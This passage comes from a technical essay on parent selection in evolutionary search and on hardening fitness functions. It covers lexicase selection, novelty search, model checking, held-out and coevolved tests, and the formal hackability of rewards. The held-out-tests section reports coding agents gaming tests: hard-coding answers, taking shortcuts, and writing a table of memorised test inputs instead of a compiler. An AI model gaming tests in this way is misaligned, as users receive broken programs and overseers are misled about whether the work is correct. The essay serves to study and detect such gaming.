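1. Put the whole population in a pool and shuffle the tests into a random order.
2. Take the first test and keep only the candidates that do best on it.
3. If one candidate is left, it becomes the parent.
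4. If several are left, discard that test and go back to step 2 with the next one.
5. If the tests run out, choose at random among the candidates that are left.

The computer shuffles the tests again for every parent, so each test has an equal chance of coming first.

Suppose a population contains 99 copies of A and one of B. Both programs pass the three easy tests with positive numbers, so those tests eliminate neither. Of the other seven tests, A passes only the five with negative numbers and B passes only the two with shuffled lists. Whichever of the seven comes first eliminates either B or every copy of A, so B becomes the parent with probability 2/7. In a tournament of seven candidates drawn with replacement, B wins only if all seven draws are B, which has probability 10^-14.

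B therefore gets about 29 of every 100 children, however many copies of A there are. If one in a thousand of B's children gets the correcting edit, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one will get it within 100 generations. The corrected program passes all ten tests, so lexicase selection chooses it every time.

Geiger, Schweim and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Lexicase Selection*, give an example in which tests measure the size of an error:

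| Candidate | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average error | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 | 17% |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 25% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2.25 | 33% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.25 | 25% |

Candidate 5 has the worst average, but it becomes the parent whenever test 4 comes first. Candidate 4 shares the best average but never becomes a parent. It ties for first place on test 1, but the next test always eliminates it.

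Lexicase selection suits what Helmuth and colleagues call uncompromising problems, where a program counts as a solution only if it does as well as possible on every test. Most programming tasks are like this. Lexicase selection suits other problems less well. For example, an engineer may want a wind turbine controller that works tolerably in both light and strong winds, and lexicase selection can discard that kind of compromise.

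### Implicit fitness sharing

Implicit fitness sharing keeps a total score, but divides the credit for each test among the candidates that pass it. If n(t) candidates pass test t, then

score = the sum of 1/n(t) over all the tests the candidate passes

In the population of 99 As and one B, each of the three tests that all 100 pass is worth 1/100 of a point. Each test with negative numbers is worth 1/99 of a point to a copy of A, while each shuffled list is worth a whole point to B. Each A therefore scores about 0.08, and B scores 2.03.

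The effect of these scores depends on how the search uses them to choose parents. If it draws parents in proportion to their scores, B's share rises to about 20 per cent in one generation and then settles at 2/7, the same share it gets from lexicase selection. Helmuth and colleagues instead used tournaments, in which only the order of the scores matters. With tournaments of seven, B would increase from one copy to about 7 and then to about 40. Each shuffled list would then be worth only 1/40, so A would score higher. B could then become a parent only if all seven draws were B, and there is an 85 per cent chance that none of the next 100 tournaments would meet that condition. A population with many kinds of program would probably fluctuate less.

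### Pareto selection, DISCO and GEPA

Multi-objective selection can treat each test as a separate goal. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. The search prefers candidates that no other candidate dominates, which together form the Pareto front. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are on the front.

With many tests, almost every candidate is on the front. None of the five candidates in the table dominates another, so this rule can't choose among them. Suppose two programs each have a 50 per cent chance of passing any given test, independently of the other results. With two tests, the first program has a 31 per cent chance of dominating the second. With ten tests the chance is 5.5 per cent, and with 100 it is about 3 in 10 trillion. Helmuth and colleagues note that people rarely use these methods with more than four or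 five goals, while genetic programming problems sometimes have 100 tests or more.

DISCO, a method by Liskowski and Krawiec, reduces the number of goals automatically. It groups tests on which the current candidates behave similarly and uses the average result in each group as one goal. For A and B, the natural groups are the five tests with negative numbers, the two shuffled lists, and the three tests that both programs pass. B is then best on the shuffled-list goal, even though that goal covers only two tests. But if the shuffled lists were grouped with the negative numbers, A would average 5/7 on that group and B only 2/7, so A would dominate B.

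GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a related rule to improve prompts for language models. A language model analyzes how a prompt failed and rewrites it. To choose the next prompt to rewrite, GEPA finds the prompts with the best score on each example and removes any that another prompt dominates. It then draws one at random, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which the prompt is best.

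If A and B were prompts with the same ten results, A would be best or tied on eight examples and B on five. GEPA would choose B with probability 5/13, or 38 per cent. A search that always rewrote the prompt with the best average would never choose it. GEPA counts copies separately, so 99 copies of A would reduce B's chance to less than 1 per cent. Exact copies should be rare, however, because GEPA keeps a new prompt only if it beats its parent on a small sample.

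### Lexicase selection in benchmark tests

Helmuth and Abdelhady (2020), in *Benchmarking Parent Selection for Program Synthesis by Genetic Programming*, compared 21 ways of choosing parents. They ran each method 100 times on each of 12 programming tasks, such as working out a Scrabble score, and ranked the methods by the number of successful runs. The table gives some of the average ranks over ten of the tasks, where 1 is the best possible.

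| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Lexicase selection with down-sampling | 2.2 |
| Lexicase selection | 6.2 |
| Implicit fitness sharing | 15.1 |
| Tournament selection | 15.2 |
| Parents in proportion to score | 18.3 |
| Novelty search | 18.8 |
| Parents at random | 18.9 |

Variants of lexicase selection had the ten best average ranks. These ranks don't show how many more runs succeeded, but such a clear ordering is unlikely to be due to chance. Implicit fitness sharing did no better than ordinary tournament selection, although it would strongly favour a lone B.

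Down-sampling means testing each generation on a small random sample of the tests. *Problem-solving benefits of down-sampled lexicase selection* (2021) examined several explanations for its success and concluded that the main benefit is that running fewer tests per candidate lets the search try more candidates with the same amount of computation.

The smaller test samples that make room for those extra candidates can eliminate programs like B. Suppose there are 100 tests in the same proportions as before, and each generation uses ten of them. In about one generation in ten, the sample will contain no shuffled list, and B will almost certainly leave no children. Down-sampled lexicase selection still ranked first, so on these tasks having more candidates apparently mattered more than keeping every specialist.

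Lexicase selection can also be slow. In the worst case, choosing parents for a population of N candidates with T tests takes on the order of TN² steps, compared with TN for tournaments (*A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection*, 2017). For 1,000 candidates and 100 tests, that is 100 million steps instead of 100,000. But the pool usually shrinks to one candidate long before the tests run out, and according to *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023), running the programs generally takes more computation than selecting among them.

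*Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) describes population size and the number of generations as "hidden" parameters of the method. Population size matters because a search that chooses few parents can miss a specialist. If a specialist is best on only one of 200 tests and wins only when that test comes first, a search that chooses 100 parents per generation has a 61 per cent chance of missing it in a given generation. With 1,000 parents, the chance is less than 1 per cent.

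### Tournaments that catch up in symbolic regression

Lexicase selection works poorly when errors are continuous, because candidates rarely tie on a test and the first test usually determines which parent is chosen. A variant, epsilon-lexicase selection, also keeps candidates within a margin of the best error on each test. The margin depends on how widely the errors vary.

Even this improved version may have little advantage over a simpler method. Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, compared it with tournaments of seven on symbolic regression, using three artificial problems and four real data sets, with 30 runs per setting. Ordinary tournaments did significantly worse on two of the artificial problems. But when both methods used a different tenth of the training data in each generation, they performed about equally well, and tournaments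 were considerably faster.

Down-sampling also made the tournament populations more varied. Changing the sample likely has some of the same effect as shuffling the tests, since different candidates score best in different generations. It is unclear whether this holds for programs that pass or fail each test, because Helmuth and Abdelhady's comparison did not include tournaments with this kind of down-sampling.

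### Good methods that lexicase selection discards

Lexicase selection preserves B because B passes tests that A fails. Many nearly right programs have no such advantage. In the earlier sorting example, the real but faulty sort passed only one test. The false sort, which returned its input unchanged, passed that test and three others. The false sort passes every test on which the two differ, so lexicase selection never chooses the real one while the false one is in the pool. The false sort also dominates the real one, so Pareto selection doesn't help either.

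The formula x² + 1 has the same problem when the correct answer is x². It is wrong by exactly 1 at every point, while the constant 1/3 is never wrong by more than 2/3 between −1 and 1, so lexicase selection would choose the constant every time.

Lexicase selection does better on the task of recognising prime numbers. From a pool of three programs (the earlier method with about 80 per cent accuracy, one that always answers "no" and one that always answers "yes"), it chooses the earlier method about 43 per cent of the time. It chooses the "no" program more often than that, and the "yes" program about 4 per cent of the time. A program that does well only on certain tests may be a useful step towards a solution, or it may just give the same answer every time, and the test results alone don't show which.

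### Novelty search

Novelty search chooses parents without scoring their progress towards the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that when small improvements lead away from a solution, a search may do better by looking for new behaviour. The designer first chooses a description of behaviour, such as where a robot ends up. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared. The most novel candidates become parents. The search still checks each candidate against the goal, but only to know when to stop.

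Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. The ordinary fitness function rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, so they ended up in the dead ends. Under novelty search, a robot that finishes in a dead end scores almost nothing once many others have finished there. The table shows how many runs solved the harder of two enclosed mazes and how many solved a version of it with two outer walls removed.

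| Parents chosen by | Enclosed maze | Maze with two walls removed |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random choice | 4 of 40 | – |

In the enclosed maze, choosing parents by score worked no better than choosing them at random. On the easier maze, choosing by novelty and choosing by closeness both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty needed about a third as many evaluations. It also found simpler networks, with 25 connections on average compared with 67 for closeness.

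The open maze shows how much novelty search depends on limits to what a candidate can do. With two walls removed, robots could keep finishing in new places in the empty space outside without learning anything about the maze. Programs have similar freedom because they can produce a practically endless variety of wrong outputs. This may be why novelty search ranked almost level with random selection on Helmuth and Abdelhady's programming tasks.

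### Descriptions of behaviour

The description of behaviour also builds in knowledge of the task. Lehman and Stanley recorded where each robot finished, which is also what determines whether it reached the goal. The search still worked when they divided the maze into only 16 squares, though it took about three times as long. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different parts of the maze then looked the same.

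When a description of behaviour replaces the score, candidates can game the description instead, by satisfying it in a way nobody intended. For example, the Pokémon player waited beside animated water to see new screens, and the comments in some ACES puzzles listed skills the code didn't use.

Quality diversity methods use both a description of each candidate and a score. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best-scoring candidate in each. If Krcah had sorted his jumping creatures into cells by body height, a tall pole could not have displaced a short creature that really jumped, because they would have been in different cells. But the pole would still have been kept as the top scorer among tall creatures, and someone would have had to notice that it didn't jump.

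Mixing novelty with lexicase selection made little difference to average rank in Helmuth and Abdelhady's comparison. Knobelty, which switches between the two at random, had an average rank of 6.1, compared with 6.2 for lexicase selection alone.

### Images that evolution could not find again

Picbreeder was a website where people bred images. Visitors picked the most appealing of 15 images as parents, and other visitors could continue breeding from the result. A small neural network drew each image by converting the position of every pixel into a shade. The networks began with a few connections and grew as they evolved. The site as a whole had no target, but its users bred recognisable images of skulls, butterflies and cars.

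In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to evolve six of these images again. They used the same kind of network and the same evolutionary method, but replaced the human choice with a score for resemblance to the target. This score gives very fine-grained partial credit, since every pixel that gets closer to the right shade can raise it. Each run had a population of 150 and lasted up to 30,000 generations.

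| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections in the original | Average connections when evolved again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 1 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | 57 | – |

Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to how little the original images resembled their ancestors. The skull, for example, descended from pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A score for resemblance to a skull gives such pictures little credit, and a more accurate score would give them even less. When the search succeeded, it matched the target piece by piece and added structure for each piece, which would explain why the new networks were so much larger.

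The comparison is weaker evidence against searching for a target than it seems, because Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after people had found them. The 74 generations behind the skull are one successful line among all the lines that Picbreeder's users followed, and none of those users had to produce a skull. Woolley and Stanley say that a person trying to breed the skull again from scratch would find it virtually impossible. The experiment is good evidence that resemblance to a target can be a poor guide, but it doesn't show that a search without a target would reach any particular image more reliably.

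### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can also match its target and still be disorganised inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network to copy the Picbreeder skull. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which makes many small corrections to reduce the error. The new network had the same layout as a rearranged version of the evolved one and drew an effectively identical skull.

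Each network turns positions into shades, so Kumar and colleagues could display the output of every internal unit as a picture. In the evolved network, the left and right halves were symmetrical from early in the network, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures were patchy, and the symmetry appeared only at the last layer. Changing a single connection in the evolved network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas such changes in the trained network distorted the whole picture.

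If the task is only to draw this one skull, the trained network isn't a structurally wrong solution, since its output needs no correction. Its disorder becomes a problem when somebody wants to build on the network. Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* with the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built some networks by hand so that one mechanism controlled both arms of the V, and trained others from scratch. They then repeatedly trained each network towards a different slope and back, using only the right arm.

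The hand-built networks kept the left arm much more accurate. In experiments with images, networks from Picbreeder had a similar advantage over trained copies. But a large change of slope could break the shared mechanism, even though the new V was still symmetrical.

The cause of the disorder is less clear because the evolved skull differs from the trained one in several ways at once. People selected its ancestors, its network grew from a small one, and nobody set a target. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a fixed target would often produce similar disorder, which fits the oversized networks in Woolley and Stanley's experiment. They also think gradient descent might avoid the disorder if people used it differently.

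Their suggestion that large language models have the same fault is more speculative. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. This is consistent with the model handling the same sum in separate ways, but it could have other causes. Stanley co-authored all three papers on internal structure, and all three rely on Picbreeder images, so results from other groups and other tasks would be useful.

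### Wrong programs that pass every test

None of these selection rules can detect a wrong program that passes every test. GenProg's false repair of a sorting program made it always return an empty list, which got the best possible result on each test. Lexicase selection would never eliminate this program, no other candidate could dominate it, and implicit fitness sharing would give it a share of the credit for every test. Novelty search would stop as soon as it found such a program, because the program meets the stated goal.

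Lexicase selection protects B only if someone has written tests that B passes and A fails. Without the two shuffled lists, A would pass all eight remaining tests and B would pass three, so lexicase selection would choose A every time.

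## Testing and hardening the fitness function

A selection rule can use only the differences that the tests reveal, so people also need to check the tests and the score. They can do some of this before the search starts by writing a few short programs, most of them deliberately bad, and working out what each would score.

### Scoring bad programs on purpose

*Outlining a Practitioner's Guide to Fitness Function Design* (Wilkerson and Tauritz, 2010) describes how to turn a problem's requirements into a score. The designer lists the requirements, decides whether the computer can check each one completely or only on samples, and turns every yes-or-no requirement into a graded one. Wilkerson and Tauritz write that without grades, evolution becomes "basically a random search". The designer then combines the grades or treats each one as a separate goal.

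One of their examples is sorting, where the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. Each item in the output earns a point for every earlier item that belongs before it and every later item that belongs after it, and equal items count as being in order. The final score is the total multiplied by the share of the input's items that appear in the output. GenProg's solution of returning an empty list would therefore earn nothing.

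The guide has no step for checking the finished score, and Wilkerson and Tauritz leave the question of how to judge the score's quality to future work. The table shows such a check on their sorting score.

| Program | Score on the list 3, 1, 2 | Average score on ten different numbers, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | 0 | 0 |
| Fills the list with copies of the first item | 2 | 9 |
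| Returns the input unchanged, because its sorting code is gone | 2 | 45 |
| Returns the input plus ten copies of its first item | 152 | 245 |
| Sorts correctly but drops the last item | 1.3 | 65 |
| Sorts correctly | 6 | 90 |

On the short list, the nearly correct sort scores lower than three programs that don't sort at all. On a list of ten numbers, it beats two of them, the one that fills the list with copies and the one that returns its input unchanged. On average, it outscores the unchanged input once lists have at least six items, so the designer could correct the ranking of those two just by using longer lists.

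The program that adds copies scores higher than a correct sort because the formula penalises missing items but not extra ones. Penalising extra items too would close the loophole. Wilkerson and Tauritz used the formula to repair faulty versions of bubble sort. Bubble sort normally only swaps items within a list, so their programs may never have been able to add copies.

They ran their system 100 times on each of six faulty programs, once with this score and once with a score that Arcuri's repair system had generated from a formal specification. On one program the success rates were 96 per cent with their score and 43 per cent with Arcuri's. On another the rates were 53 and 66 per cent, and on the other four they differed by at most two percentage points. Two reasonable scores can therefore perform very differently on the same bug, and a designer would probably discover this only from trial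 runs. Checks by hand take a few minutes but find only the shortcuts that somebody thinks of.

### A higher score for passing every test

Designers sometimes add a gate, a condition that a candidate must meet before it can earn more than a certain score. Suppose a program scores 1 if it passes every test and half its pass rate otherwise, so a program that fails any test scores below 0.5. In the earlier task of finding the largest number, a correct program scores 1. Program A, which returns the last item, scores 0.4, and program B, which has one wrong starting value, scores 0.25.

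A correct program now scores far higher, but A still scores 1.6 times as much as B. If the computer draws parents in proportion to their scores, A replaces B exactly as fast as before. Tournaments use only the order of the scores, which also hasn't changed.

The four-bit trap behaves the same way. A gate can give 1111 a score of 1 and divide every other string's score by six, so that 0000 gets 0.5. The right answer then scores highest, but the order of the strings stays the same, so a search that flips one bit at a time still ends at 0000 seven times in eight.

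With a plain pass rate, a program that passes every test already has the top score, and many program searches stop as soon as they find one. The gate, which caps the score of any program that fails a test, matters more when the score also rewards something besides passing tests. Suppose speed can add up to 0.5 to the pass rate. A fast program that passes 80 per cent of the tests can then score 1.3, while a slow correct one scores 1.1. If the gate caps the fast program's total at 0.5, the correct program scores higher. A false repair that passes every test still gets the full score.

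### Model checking with a safety gate

A model checker can examine far more behaviour than a test suite. It explores every possible order of events in a finite system and determines whether a stated property always holds. An ordinary model checker answers yes or no, which gives a search little to follow. Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, therefore grade each property on four levels:

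1. No execution of the program satisfies it.
2. Some executions satisfy it.
3. An execution can violate it only by passing up, infinitely many times, a path that would satisfy it.
4. Every execution satisfies it.

They used these grades to evolve code for two processes that share a resource. The processes must never use it at the same time, and each must eventually get its turn. One version of the task has seven formal requirements. A program with no waiting code satisfies six of them, because nothing holds a process up. It violates only the rule against simultaneous use, so a plain sum would give it a very high score.

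Katz and Peled prevent this by giving a program no credit for letting processes make progress while it violates the safety rule. As a side effect, a program that makes both processes wait forever now outranks the empty one, because it is perfectly safe. The search can improve on that program only because the other requirements give more credit once a process can enter the critical section when the other isn't trying to.

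They gave program length a small penalty instead of a limit. In one run, a mutation added a line that did nothing useful yet, which lowered the score slightly. A later mutation changed a loop condition so that the program used the line, producing a complete solution similar to Dekker's algorithm, a classic method for this problem. A hard limit that ruled out the extra line would have blocked this route.

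A hard gate therefore suits a requirement whose violation makes the other credit meaningless, as with safety here, while a soft penalty suits a fault that the search might have to pass through to reach a good program. Among repair systems, Wilkerson and Tauritz's gives a crashing program the minimum score, while Arcuri's skips the error, keeps running the program, and counts a fault. The two systems differ in too many other ways for their results to show which rule is better.

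Each of Katz and Peled's runs started with 150 random programs and lasted up to 2,000 rounds. They found known algorithms and two others that they consider arguably simpler than Peterson's, another standard solution. They don't report how many runs failed. The user has to write the requirements in formal logic, and the number of possible states grows so quickly with the size of the system that the method suits only small ones. No general procedure can check a program for every possible number of processes, so when a program had to work for any number, they checked many particular cases and kept the ones that earlier candidates had failed.

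### Counterexamples from a solver

For some programs without loops, a solver can check every input at once. The user supplies a formal statement of what the output should be, and the solver either proves the program correct or returns an input on which the program fails. The search then adds that input to its tests. Krawiec, Błądek and Swan named this method counterexample-driven genetic programming in 2017.

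Katz and Peled had used a similar loop to evolve a program that averages two whole numbers, rounding down. An early candidate added the numbers and halved the sum. The solver rejected it by finding two large numbers whose sum was too big for the computer to store. With 8-bit numbers, for example, 200 + 100 becomes 44, and the program returns 22 instead of 150.

The next candidate halved each number before adding. This avoids the overflow but fails when both numbers are odd, so 3 and 5 give 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 4. The solver found such a case, which also became a test. The search then produced a correct program, which adds the bits the two numbers share to half the value of the bits in which they differ, so 3 and 5 give 1 + 3 = 4.

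This method can guarantee that the final program is correct for every input of a given size, which no ordinary test suite can do. Running the saved tests is also faster than calling the solver, so the search can use them to compare most candidates. The main drawback is that the method needs a formal statement, which is hard to write for a task such as making a web server behave well. Katz and Peled describe successful examples but give no success rates.

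Adding counterexamples to the tests doesn't necessarily correct the ranking of incomplete programs. Suppose the largest-number task starts with only the eight easy tests, all of which A passes. The solver rejects A and returns the list 5, 2, which becomes the ninth test. If the search sends the solver only programs that pass every current test, it won't check A again. A passes eight of the nine tests and B passes four, so the search will no longer accept A as a solution but will still prefer it as a parent. Lexicase selection could use the new test to keep B.

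### Held-out tests

Held-out tests don't require a formal specification. The designer compares the winning solution's results on these tests with its results on the tests that guided the search, as Smith and colleagues did with GenProg's patches. How useful the comparison is depends on which tests the designer holds back.

*EvilGenie* tested three coding agents from 2025 on 145 hard programming-contest problems with clear requirements. It held back 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to ten, and let the agents read and edit the rest, which made cheating easy. In nine cases, a program passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Two of those programs contained hard-coded answers, and three used shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

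The comparison flags only programs that pass the visible tests but fail the held-out ones, so it also missed some faults. Three of Claude Code's shortcut solutions passed both sets, and another 27 programs with shortcuts or hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests. GPT-5, which judged programs by reading their code, did better. On the clear problems, it raised one false alarm and had no known misses, though the researchers compared the judges on only 12 confirmed cases and didn't examine every program GPT-5 cleared.

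*EvilGenie* concludes that held-out tests added little to review by a language model, a method similar to Vesper's separate check. But the tests usually cost less to run than a language model, and text hidden in a program can't influence their results, so they may work well as a filter before a closer review.

*EvilGenie* drew its held-out tests at random from the original suite, so they had the same gaps. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) instead uses held-out tests that combine features the visible tests check one at a time. For a database, the visible tests check features such as joining two tables or grouping rows, and the held-out tests use these features together in a single query, as users will according to the written specification. The benchmark has 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel.

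The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between the two pass rates was often large. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on reference programs of under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those of over 25,000 lines. In place of a compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Giving the agents more steps didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

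Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in language models, points out that passing visible tests and failing held-out ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking. An agent may have tried honestly to combine the features and failed. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits that explanation too. Either way, the program is equally broken for a user, and the held-out tests reveal it.

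These tests take a lot of work to write. *SpecBench* averages 93 per task, and each task needs a complete reference program to show that passing them all is possible. The tests also stop being independent if the search selects candidates by their results, because they then become part of the fitness function.

### Tests that evolve against the candidates

A fixed test suite becomes less informative as the candidates improve. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, noticed this while evolving sorting networks to sort 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. A sorting network sorts a list through a fixed sequence of comparisons and swaps. After a few generations, nearly every network passed most of the tests, so those tests no longer separated good networks from better ones.

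Hillis then evolved the tests too. A second population consisted of groups of 10 to 20 lists, and each group scored a point for every list that the network it was tested against failed to sort. When one imperfect kind of network became common, tests that exposed its fault did well and spread. The best network needed 65 comparisons without evolving tests and 61 with them, one more than the best network then known. With evolving tests, each network also needed fewer tests per generation. Hillis says these runs were consistently better and faster, but he doesn't say how many there were.

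Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, provide much stronger evidence. Their candidates were rules for updating a row of 149 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell changes according to its own value and the values of the three cells on either side. The row should eventually become all ones if it began with more ones than zeros, and all zeros otherwise.

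A rule that always produces zeros is right about half the time. A better but still flawed kind of rule looks for a long block of identical cells and spreads it across the row. This often works, because long blocks of ones are more common in rows with many ones. The best rules instead combine information from distant parts of the row through moving patterns. Pagie and Mitchell counted how many runs found a rule of this last kind:

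| Source of the test rows | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| New random rows each generation | 2 |
| Rows whose number of ones evolves, in random positions | 23 |
| Rows whose exact pattern evolves | 86 |

All three versions tested each candidate on nine rows per generation, so the winning version didn't use more tests. It succeeded largely because its tests evolved to include misleading blocks, such as a long run of ones in a row that was mostly zeros. Rules that spread blocks then lost their high scores, without anyone having to identify the flaw in advance, and better strategies could develop.

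The best rules from successful runs were less accurate when the exact test patterns evolved, averaging 76 per cent on random rows, compared with 80 per cent when only the number of ones evolved. Pagie and Mitchell think the less accurate rules had adapted to unusual tests. The two populations can also cycle, with tests switching between mostly zeros and mostly ones while candidates switch between two constant answers. In this experiment, candidates competed only with neighbours on a grid, which helps prevent such cycles.

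The tests can also become so hard that every candidate fails them all, so the score no longer guides the search. Researchers call this disengagement. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) reports that making the tests less severe helped in a simple model and looked promising for sorting networks.

### Tests that may be wrong

Counting ones and sorting are convenient tasks for evolving tests because a computer can work out the right answer to any new test. For most programming tasks it can't, so some systems have a language model write the tests and expected answers. A wrong test can then penalise a correct program.

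*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) evolves programs and tests together and keeps a probability that each one is correct. Every test result changes these probabilities. The table shows how much one result changes a program's odds of being correct under the paper's settings, without a factor that can slow the updates.

| Test | Program passes | Program fails |
|---|---|---|
| Example from the problem statement | odds × 5 | odds × 0 |
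| Generated test, 90 per cent likely to be valid | odds × 4.4 | odds × 0.11 |
| New generated test, 20 per cent likely to be valid | odds × 1.17 | odds × 0.95 |

A program must pass all the examples because they are known to be right. Failing a generated test only lowers the program's score, by an amount that depends on the system's confidence in the test. Without the examples, wrong programs and wrong tests could keep confirming each other.

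Programs evolved with only the examples as tests solved 41.4 per cent of 37 hard problems. Adding a fixed set of generated tests raised this to 44.1 per cent, and evolving the tests too raised it to 49.6 per cent. The last gain amounts to about two problems, and results varied by several points across the three runs, so it could be due to chance.

*ACE* (2026), which also has a language model write difficult tests, discards any test that every candidate fails, because such tests usually had invalid inputs. This rule can also discard the most useful tests. If every candidate returned the last item of a list, all of them would fail on a shuffled list, and the rule would discard the one test that exposes their shared fault.

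### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Better tests make a score more accurate. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how accurate a score must be in reinforcement learning before raising it can never make things worse. The paper calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable with respect to each other, though one may still rate two policies equal where the other doesn't.

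"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proved that over all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only in two trivial cases, when one of them gives every policy the same value or when both rank all policies in the same order. Potential-based shaping falls under the second case. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

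One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. Suppose the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot always either cleans a given room or leaves it, the reward never reverses the owner's ranking, because a plan that scores higher includes at least one more of the two counted rooms, which makes up for skipping the kitchen.

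This protection disappears when policies can choose actions at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, gets an average reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to its owner. One that always cleans only the kitchen gets no reward but is worth 1. In general, a policy's probabilities can be adjusted by arbitrarily small amounts, and if two reward functions assign different values to actions, some small adjustment will raise one total and lower the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem.

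There are exceptions when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that if at least two policies in the set behave differently, every reward can be paired with another that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither constant nor equivalent to it. This result covers the set of all deterministic policies, but most simplified rewards are still hackable. For example, a reward that counted only the attic would score the robot higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms.

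Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is strict, arguably too strict, because a single reversed pair makes two rewards hackable even if no learner would ever encounter it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a more favourable result by comparing only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under its repaired reward.

The definition can also be too lenient for evolutionary search. In the four-bit trap, suppose the true goal is 1 for 1111 and 0 for every other string. The trap's score and this goal are an unhackable pair, because no wrong string scores higher than 1111. But the other fifteen strings are equal under the true goal, so the definition allows the trap's score to rank them in any order, including the one that leads the search to 0000.
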